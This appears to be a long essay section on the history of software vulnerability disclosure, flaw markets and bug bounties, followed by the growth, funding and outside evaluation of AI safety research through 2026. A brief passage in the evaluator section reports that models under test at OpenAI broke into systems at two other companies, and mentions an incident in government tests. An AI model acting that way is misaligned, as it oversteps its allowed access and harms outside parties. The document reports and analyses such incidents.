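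The embargo ended because someone other than Chen noticed the public repair and publicly explained what it was for, not because of Chen's report. The developers then released the details. The post describes two separate weaknesses. Long embargoes are risky because several groups with AI tools may be searching the same code, and AI also makes it easy to check every public change for a hidden security fix. In the post's test, three AI models were given the repair and all identified it as a security fix. When given only the altered lines of code, one rated this as certain, one as probable and one as unlikely. The post notes that each model was run only once.

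Copy Fail had just drawn researchers' attention to that part of Linux, so a flaw there was more likely to be found twice than an obscure one such as Ines's. Nine hours is one observation and may be far from typical. But a 90-day embargo makes sense only if rediscovery is rare, and the 2017 rediscovery rates come from people searching mostly by hand. The post recommends very short embargoes that get shorter over time, and predicts that AI will help defenders write patches fast enough.

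The second part may be harder, because schools and banks still have to install the patch and a shorter embargo gives vendors less time to test it. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, makes a broader version of this argument in an article whose abstract appears in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026). She calls for governments, vendors and operators to coordinate patching on a large scale and invest in automated repair, because AI now finds flaws faster than anyone fixes them.

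### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, working independently, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. Because the flaws are mathematical, they affect any program that uses the methods, however carefully written, and no single vendor could repair them. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods, and they are withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses.

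The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, but they advised everyone to move sooner to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods that uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to make the move themselves in several years, and they rescheduled it for the first half of 2027.

Schneier made an exception for critical systems that nobody could easily fix, and it fits this case well because replacing the internet's cryptography takes years. Users can also act on the warning without knowing the details, just as Halden's customers could install version 4.3 without knowing what was wrong with 4.2. Even the name of an affected method might help an attacker who has a strong AI model, as the clues in CERT's xterm advisory helped Pavel Kankovsky.

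The silence also caused problems, however. A bank that has to replace hundreds of systems still does not know which to replace first. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) called the disclosure "messy and confusing" and described increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. The government had added to the confusion on 2 December. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) warned of "a significant threat" in its own notice, but its joint statement with two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

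Outsiders cannot check the December findings either, and have to rely on the word of the companies and the government they consulted. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use, so publication carried little risk. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code.

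The choice of whom to tell first is also open to question. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks foreign ones, so it could have reasons for keeping a weakness secret that an ordinary vendor would not have. Nothing in the statement suggests that the NSA has used these weaknesses. The statement does not mention telling other governments or foreign companies, which rely on much of the same cryptography.

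The companies also answered people who wanted American laboratories to stop such research. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument for doing the research and for moving quickly to new methods. It also means that secrecy can help only for a limited time, since a laboratory elsewhere may already be close to the same result.

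The case for withholding the methods is therefore strong while most of the internet still depends on the old cryptography, but the case for setting no end date is weaker. CERT/CC made vendors and finders work to a date that everyone knew, and even Culp wanted the flaw itself announced once a patch existed. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said when they will publish their findings, either by giving a date or by naming a stage in the move to new cryptography.

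## Companies that pay for flaws

On 7 August 2002, the day after Symantec completed its purchase of SecurityFocus, iDefense emailed several people who published flaws for free and offered to buy their next ones. iDefense sold security warnings to subscribers. *Bug Finders* (Delio, 2002) described the prevailing view that people should look for flaws either as employees or as volunteers. Netscape had offered $1,000 for flaws in its own software in 1995, but few vendors had followed, and a finder who asked for money still risked being accused of extortion. iDefense avoided that problem by paying for flaws in other companies' products.

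bacano (2002), in *IDEFENSE PAYING $$$ FOR VULNS*, a message to the Full-Disclosure list, quotes the terms. A newcomer could earn up to $200 for a flaw with a working exploit, and a regular contributor up to $400. The finder had to wait at least a week before publishing, and in that week iDefense could report the flaw to its customers. It paid $50 extra if nobody else got advance notice, or $75 extra if the finder gave up the right to publish altogether. Ines could therefore have sold her Postrider flaw, her exploit and her right to describe them on Bugtraq for at most $275. If somebody else had posted the flaw while iDefense was checking it, she would have got nothing.

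Finders complained mostly that iDefense paid too little. One noted that Microsoft estimated the cost of a patch at $100,000 and thought iDefense should pay a tenth of that. Georgi Guninski suggested "some kind of 'trade union'". H. D. Moore told Delio that the payments were trivial compared with what iDefense would earn by reselling the information. Marquis Grove, who worked for a security news site, at first thought cash would corrupt finders, but then reflected that everyone else had been making money from their work. Another researcher, A. J. Reznor, asked how long it would be before "someone sinister" offered more.

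By the last quarter of 2005, iDefense was telling its clients about flaws an average of 60 days before vendors released a patch (iDefense, 2006). CERT/CC had also sold early warnings, but iDefense shared some of the money with whoever found the flaw. People who could not afford a subscription still had to wait.

### The Zero Day Initiative

TippingPoint, a division of the network equipment maker 3Com, sold devices that inspect network traffic and block attacks, so it could protect its customers from a flaw without telling them about it. In July 2005, 3Com launched the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), named after "zero-day" flaws, for which no patch exists yet (3Com, 2005). If Ines had sold her flaw to the ZDI, TippingPoint would have told Halden and sent its customers' devices a filter, perhaps one that dropped any message with an overlong sender's name. The customers would have learned what the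 filter was for only when Halden released a patch (Network Computing, *3Com Offers Zero-Day Bounty*, 2005).

A filter reveals less about a flaw than a written warning does, so it is safer for people who don't have the filter. They are still exposed for longer than customers are. The first flaw ZDI bought was in Veritas NetBackup, a backup program, and Help Net Security's *3Com’s Zero Day Initiative Alleviates First Threat Discovered Through Program* reports that customers had protection for nearly a month before the patch. Later, according to Computer Weekly, customers were protected an average of 72 days before a patch.

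Sellers signed an agreement not to discuss the flaw until 3Com had published it. In return, they didn't have to deal with the vendor. Marc Maiffret of eEye said in eWeek's *3Com Pays Up for Vulnerability Data* (2005) that spending a year working with Microsoft on a patch was "too much work for a sensible person". Competition also raised prices. iDefense doubled its standard rates in response to ZDI, according to eWeek's *Price War*.

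ZDI has changed owners several times and has belonged to the security company Trend Micro since 2015. It pays finders before it tells the vendor and takes no money from vendors for the reports. It now has more than 19,000 outside researchers, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *FAQs*, and its loyalty scheme adds up to 25 per cent to each payment. It does not accept anonymous sellers, or residents of five countries, including Iran and North Korea. ZDI expels anyone who shares a flaw they have sold to it, but a vendor cannot rely on that silence to keep the flaw hidden, because ZDI publishes an advisory if no patch appears within ZDI's deadline, usually 120 days. It first did so in 2011, according to *15 Years of the Zero Day Initiative* (Gorenc, 2020).

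### Charlie Miller's two sales

One evening in the summer of 2005 Charlie Miller, who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA) for five years, found a flaw in a common Linux program that attackers could exploit over a network. He wanted to sell it legally but had no idea what it was worth. Miller (2007), in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, collected what prices he could find:

| What was for sale | Price | Who gave the figure |
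|---|---|---|
| "Some exploits" | $200,000–$250,000 | A government official, on what "some people" pay |
| A significant, reliable exploit | $125,000 | Adriel Desautels of SNOsoft |
| An Internet Explorer exploit | $60,000–$120,000 | H. D. Moore |
| A Windows Vista exploit | $50,000 | Raimund Genes of Trend Micro |
| Flaws bought by ZDI and iDefense | $2,000–$10,000 | David Maynor of SecureWorks |
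| A Microsoft Excel flaw | At least $1,200 | Bids on eBay before it removed the auction |
| A flaw in Mozilla's software | $500 | Mozilla's own bounty |

These are estimates, and some come from people with an interest in high prices. SNOsoft, for example, which Hewlett-Packard had threatened over the Tru64 exploit in 2002, was now a broker that arranged one or two sales a month. But the gap between the top and the middle of the table is too wide for exaggeration alone to explain, and it probably reflects what the buyers wanted. ZDI and iDefense told the vendor about the flaws they bought, so their head start ended when the vendor released a patch. A buyer who wanted to break into computers could use a flaw until someone fixed it.

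Sellers were in a weak position. A flaw can lose all its value overnight if somebody else publishes or patches it, which puts more time pressure on the seller than on the buyer. The seller also has to prove that the flaw exists, and a buyer who has seen the proof may no longer need to pay. Even a hint can reveal too much. If Ines told a buyer that she could take over Postrider by overflowing its memory, a competent programmer could look through the code that reads incoming mail and find the missing check. Buyers also take a risk, because the seller still knows about the flaw after the sale and might sell it again. Each side therefore has to trust the other, which favours sellers who already have contacts in the trade.

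Miller had a friend with government contacts. After a long dispute with the NSA over whether the flaw was classified, the friend offered it to several agencies for a 10 per cent commission. One agency offered $10,000. Another agreed to Miller's price of $80,000, on condition that the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux. It agreed so quickly that he suspected he had asked too little. He handed the exploit over for testing and waited more than two weeks. Growing nervous, he posted a hash of it to Full-Disclosure, hidden in a message in which he pretended to be looking for a researcher called Gobbles. The hash would let him prove later that he had written the exploit by that date, but he still had no way to force the agency to pay. He settled for $50,000 with no conditions and was paid in September 2006.

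His second attempt to sell a flaw failed. In January 2007 an acquaintance found a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint, and Miller guessed that a company might pay $20,000 for it. Offers started at $5,000, and a foreign security company eventually agreed to pay $12,000. Then he learned that Microsoft had already patched the flaw, 24 days after his acquaintance found it. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, had argued that two people were very unlikely to find the same flaw, and Miller considered this case a counterexample.

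These are only two sales, both by a man with unusual contacts, but a seller without them would presumably have done worse. Prices were rising, however. Miller noted in slides for a June 2007 talk that iDefense was offering $16,000 to $24,000 for a flaw in certain server programs, including Sendmail, which does the same job as Postrider. In 2002, a regular contributor could have earned at most $400 for a flaw and exploit, before any bonus.

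### Governments as rival buyers

Miller did not name the agency that paid him or say whether anyone told the program's developers about the flaw. Experts quoted in Redmond Magazine's *Researchers Seek Cash for Software Flaws* (2007) said that government agencies bought flaws to break into computers for national security or criminal investigations, rather than to warn the public. Reznor had worried in 2002 about sinister bidders. Some of the highest bidders were governments, whose purchases could leave their own citizens exposed to the same flaws.

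In 2009 Miller and other researchers took up the slogan "No more free bugs". Vendors could respond by paying, but Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, doubted that they could pay enough. *Google and Microsoft can’t outbid the US govt* (Cluley, 2012) reports a talk that year in which he said the two companies would "never win a bidding war with the NSA". He was probably right, but vendors don't have to win over every seller. Many finders want the flaw fixed and their name on the advisory, and a moderate payment may be enough for them. Soghoian's point applies mainly to sellers who don't care what the buyer does with the flaw.

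Regulating government purchases is difficult. The Internet Governance Project pointed out that exploits are invisible, that buyer and seller both want to hide the deal, and that the same skills and code serve legitimate security work. When the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, was extended to cover exploits, the rules burdened the wrong buyer. ZDI had to complete export paperwork to buy flaws that it was going to report to the vendor.

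### Vendors start their own bounties

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, started its $500 bug bounty in 2004, and Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* traces the spread of bounties from there to social media companies and the Pentagon. Google and Microsoft started bounties in the first half of the 2010s. Gorenc recalls that some vendors were unprepared for the reports their bounties attracted and had to scramble to deal with them. Google paid out $17 million in 2025, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, and the company's largest single reward was $605,000, for an Android flaw in 2022.

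Most companies that offer bounties hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to help run them. The platform publishes the rules, receives the reports and passes on the money. *The platformization of cybersecurity* describes how a few such platforms came to organise much of the reporting of flaws.

The platforms solved some of Miller's problems. Ines no longer needs a friend in government to find a buyer, and she can often look up the range of rewards in advance. If Halden has a bounty, she also has its permission to test Postrider within the rules, which protects her better under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act than good intentions would. Some people now earn a living from the kind of work that SNOsoft was threatened for in 2002.

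But Halden still sees the flaw before deciding what to pay, and now it is also the company the flaw embarrasses. It sets the scope, so it can exclude an old version of Postrider that thousands of schools still use. It judges the severity, which determines the reward. If its rules forbid publication without its consent, it can also accept the report, pay Ines and never fix the flaw. ZDI requires silence too, but it has little reason to protect Halden, and its deadline limits how long the silence lasts.

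Microsoft paid ZDI's own researchers $125,000 for a way to bypass new protections in Internet Explorer, then chose not to fix everything they had reported. ZDI published the unfixed part and gave the money to charity. A student who depended on Microsoft's next payment, or who had signed a stricter agreement, would have found it much harder to do the same.

Ellis and Stevens interviewed hackers about this work for *Bounty Everything*, a 2022 report from the research institute Data & Society. They found that bounty hunters do piecework without job security, on terms that vary by company. They argue that the programmes depend on vulnerable workers to fix insecure systems. In *Report Launch*, a short post about the study, Stevens added that the industry "encloses flaws", meaning that knowledge that might once have gone to a public list becomes a company's private property.

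Bounty programs usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so two hunters can do the same week's work and one of them earns nothing, while a salaried tester would be paid either way. This supports the description of bug hunting as piecework. However, interviews cannot show how many hunters are badly off, and some people may prefer occasional paid work to an office job.

### AI-written reports

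Bounties made it profitable to send in a report that might be right, and AI made such reports almost effortless to write. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were among the first to give up on bounties. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it. According to LWN, he also tried banning offenders, who could open new accounts the next day, and shaming them in public, which helped a little. The project ended its bounty at the end of January 2026.

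In March, curl went back to taking reports through HackerOne, and Stenberg described the result in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. Nearly all showed signs of AI, but most were now very good. About 15 or 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before the flood. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only guessing. Better models must also have helped, because maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and Python, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. He expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record for the project.

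Programmes that pay for reports had a harder time. Computing reported that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and that most were false or poor. HackerOne's submissions rose by 76 per cent in the year to March, according to *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*, while the share that were valid stayed at 25 per cent. If those figures are right, the valid and invalid reports sent to HackerOne's clients both rose by about 76 per cent, and somebody had to read them all to find the valid ones.

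Google first responded by cutting rewards. It lowered the base reward for memory errors in its Chrome browser to $500 and asked for short reports with proof that the flaw exists. Researchers told SecurityWeek that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their former size. On 1 October 2026 Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027, because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". That programme had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw since 2022 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google still accepts reports of supply-chain problems through the programme, and its other bounties remain open.

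Other companies have become choosier about whom they deal with. In July, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Some programmes have introduced stricter background checks. These measures save time but favour people with a record, so a student who has found one good flaw but has no reputation is in the same position Ines was in at the start.

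Even accurate reports can overwhelm a project that has nobody to fix the flaws. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies had supported since 2012, put 80 per cent of its payouts towards finding flaws and 20 per cent towards repairing them. In March 2026 it stopped taking submissions after awarding more than $1.5 million. HackerOne's explanation, quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, was that AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them. The pause also ended rewards at Node.js, a project whose software runs many websites and which had relied on the fund since 2016. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* stresses that the decision was not the project's.

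## AI safety research between nonprofits, laboratories, universities and government

AI safety research began with people who had no standing in the AI industry. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer aged 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with money from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first Yudkowsky wanted to build a machine more intelligent than people as soon as possible. Within a few years he decided that such a machine might destroy humanity, and the institute began working to prevent that.

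The institute could pay only a few researchers, so most of the discussion took place on mailing lists and blogs, and from 2009 on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had given the subject a base at a university in 2005, when he opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the field to Yudkowsky and Bostrom in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, and also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good.

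Anyone could post on LessWrong, as on Bugtraq, but the posts were much harder to check. When Peter Shipley published the xterm commands, strangers tried them on their own machines within hours. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about machines that nobody had built, and most AI researchers ignored their work. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), early safety work was about powerful systems that might themselves behave harmfully, whereas computer security was about human attackers.

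### From forums to laboratories

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached wealthy readers. In January 2015 Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which used part of it to fund 37 research projects, many of them at universities. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper turned the old worries into five problems that engineers could work on, so a student could now write a thesis on AI safety without defending a prediction about superintelligence. One problem was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. Another was how to supervise work that people cannot check in full.

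Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, moved from Google to OpenAI, where he became vice president of research, and left to co-found Anthropic in 2021. By then OpenAI and DeepMind had their own safety teams, which outside funders had encouraged. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, and got a seat on its board. The foundation hoped to influence a leading laboratory from the inside.

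Former laboratory staff also founded the best-known outside evaluator. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, left OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, also from OpenAI, built a team there that tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous abilities before their release in 2023. The team became a separate nonprofit, METR, that December. Britain and the United States had announced government AI safety institutes the month before, and in 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the American one.

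METR now provides some of the field's infrastructure. At least one government unit uses Hawk, its free software for running large numbers of tests, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). But METR can test an unreleased model only if the company that owns it agrees. Ines could find the flaw in Postrider on her own computer, whereas an outsider without an agreement must wait until the model is released, and even then cannot see how the company trained it.

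### How many people, and how much money

Stephen McAleese estimated in a 2025 LessWrong post that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy and other non-technical work. McAleese listed organisations and estimated the staff of each, a method that easily misses people scattered through universities and large companies.

Roytburg and Miller counted authors instead. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords and had a language model check the matches, which left 2,874 papers purely on safety. Of the 9,634 authors who had written only on safety, 1,233 had at least two papers in the collection. The collection excludes much of what laboratories and nonprofits publish on their own websites. The number of repeat authors is close to McAleese's total despite the different methods, so a core of one or two thousand people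 is plausible for 2025. The field has probably grown since then.

Neither total shows how many of these people work in laboratories, which seldom publish the size of their safety teams. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, but did not give a number. The available figures for money cover different years and mean different things:

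| Setting | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | About $46 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 | McAleese's estimate from its published grants |
| Evaluation nonprofit | About $5 million for each of METR's main lines of work in 2026 | METR's appeal to donors |
| British government | £100 million to start the taskforce that became its institute | Government announcement, 2023 |
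| US government | Up to $10 million for its institute in 2024 | Congress's spending law |
| Laboratory and consultancy | At least $1 billion each from Anthropic and Accenture over five years | The companies' stated expectations |

METR's figure, from its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), is what it hoped to raise, not what it received. The companies' figure, from Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), is what they plan to spend. If they carry out the plan, each will spend an average of $200 million a year on building capacity for independent evaluation, more than four times what Open Philanthropy gave to the whole field in 2023. University spending on safety is hard to separate out, because a professor may work on safety for part of the week and use the same students and computers for other research.

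### Three shocks to funding

The FTX Future Fund, started in February 2022 by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and AI was one of its priorities. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX's creditors also had a claim to money that grantees had already received. The Alignment Research Center said it would return $1.25 million, and the bankruptcy managers sought records of $6.5 million paid to another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety.

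FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. Anthropic kept the money because FTX had bought shares, which the bankruptcy managers could sell to someone else. FTX's collapse therefore hurt nonprofits much more than it hurt Anthropic.

The field then relied even more on Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2024 the couple's foundation withdrew from several areas of giving. The nonprofit that runs LessWrong lost the foundation's support and had to ask readers for $3 million. As with CVE, the users of a shared service had no say, although CVE nearly stopped because of a contract that few people were watching, while these donors chose to withdraw and were free to do so.

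Government funding was vulnerable to changes in policy. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with instructions to serve as industry's main contact for voluntary testing and to resist burdensome foreign regulation. The international network that links such institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name. Researchers who had joined either institute to study the social harms of AI had reason to leave. But Britain's institute changed less than its new name suggests, and it started a £15 million fund for research on controlling AI systems five months after the renaming.

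### Do laboratories absorb their critics?

Some evidence suggests that AI researchers are moving into companies, as the hackers who joined @stake did. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and took its seat on OpenAI's board, also moved to a company in 2025, when he joined Anthropic, where his wife is president.

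People who join a laboratory to work on safety also depend on its priorities. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" before joining Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also resigned, told *Fortune* that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term risks had left.

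For years, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. The company dropped the practice after journalists revealed it in May 2024. The next month, former OpenAI employees and others warned in an open letter that AI companies stifled criticism and had retaliated against people who spoke out, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*.

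These cases suggest that laboratories sometimes tried to silence critics, but not that they succeeded. Leike criticised OpenAI publicly and still found work at a competitor. Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking most of his family's wealth, and founded a nonprofit. Christiano and Barnes had moved from a laboratory to organisations that test laboratories' models. Someone with rare skills and several possible employers can speak more freely than Dan Geer could at @stake.

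Co-authorship studies offer another, indirect test. Roytburg and Miller compared safety researchers with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased decisions. In their network of authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. About 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the groups. If safety researchers mostly work with each other, few of their co-authors will question their assumptions.

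This does not show that laboratories caused the separation, because Roytburg and Miller did not compare company authors with independent ones. The divide is also less sharp than the main figure suggests, since 51 per cent of the authors in the network had used the vocabulary of both fields. But the separation helps answer the question of whom the field shut out. Many ethics researchers thought that work on distant catastrophes took money and attention away from people whom AI was already harming, and they built their own conferences and careers.

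### Letters from employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the first day, and Willison (2026) later listed 1,324.

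It is hard to believe that so many people would have signed such a letter if they had stopped thinking critically, but they risked very little by signing. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed, and OpenAI supported the aim in a company statement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers also asked Washington to act and did not demand that their employers stop anything. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to an employee who disagreed with the chief executive.

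An earlier letter is better evidence. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, so the signers were opposing business their employers wanted.

A laboratory's response to its own test results could be better evidence of its testers' influence than a letter. Suppose a laboratory shelved a finished model because it failed alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Delaying a major product costs money and helps competitors, so the decision would suggest that the testers had some influence.

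In that case, however, safety might also be profitable, because customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A harder case would be a model that customers liked and only the safety staff thought dangerous. If the laboratory wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, outsiders would have few ways to judge whether its next model was safer.

### Evaluators inside the company

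METR has reviewed Anthropic's work in increasing detail. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic responded by giving METR more access, whereas @stake had dismissed Geer at once for offending a client.

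METR had also begun to assess whole companies, which matters because a laboratory may use its strongest models internally for months before releasing them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see confidential evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to METR, the companies could decide which of that evidence it disclosed but could not edit its conclusions.

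From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked at Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

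Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication, and the evaluators disclosed that it had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable fear. METR had kept the right to tell readers that something was missing and whether its findings depended on it. CERT/CC's vague advisories also left administrators without details, but administrators could at least test their own machines, while readers of METR's assessment have no comparable way to check it.

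METR also disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Its decision to publish this disagreement suggests that it wasn't simply repeating Anthropic's views.

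Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff and had only powers that Anthropic could take away. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Similar ties might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

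The complaint about staffing is hard to dispute. The work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Gyges was also right about power, since METR was there by invitation. The complaint about closeness is weaker because METR did criticise Anthropic, though outsiders can't tell whether it would have been harsher on a company it knew less well.

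Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they evaluate are a separate problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consultancy that also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its evaluation unit may feel less secure. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better.

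Evaluators can also cause harm, and in 2026 nobody had the job of checking them. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into systems at two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident during its own tests, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026). METR (2026) searched its own evaluations and found no evidence that a model had attacked anyone outside. All three organisations investigated themselves. Moody added that OpenAI seemed to have known about another incident for months before announcing it, which is a good reason not to rely on self-investigation alone.

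### Amodei's plan and the Paris Call

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier laboratory admit outside evaluators, and promised that Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei ran the company that was winning the race, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic and other companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

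By November, Amodei wanted legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks, undergo outside testing and audits, and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because he feared authoritarian states would get ahead.

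A law would address Gyges's point about power, because a company could no longer end an evaluation by withdrawing its invitation. It could also make testing so expensive that only the largest companies could afford it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. Anthropic has a commercial interest in slowing its competitors, but the plan would slow Anthropic too. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by applying the strictest requirements only to the most capable models and choosing the evaluators themselves.

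Governments and companies signed the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November at a meeting hosted by President Macron. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine of each. The declaration remained open to new signers, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Later signings probably explain the extra countries on the Dutch list, including Britain and Japan, but not the absence of the Japanese company Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

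The signers agreed to develop common methods for evaluating models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also planned a public collection of testing methods and results. This could help outsiders more than another confidential assessment, because a university group could repeat a published test and compare the results. Governments promised confidential channels through which employees could report serious risks without retaliation, which OpenAI's staff had lacked in 2024.

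The promises about outside testing are weaker. One passage commits the signers to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but the developers commit only to supporting it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. The declaration sets no common limit on risk and does not settle who should pay the evaluators. A company that signed can still choose and pay its own evaluator and decide which evidence the public sees.

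## Reporting flaws in AI models

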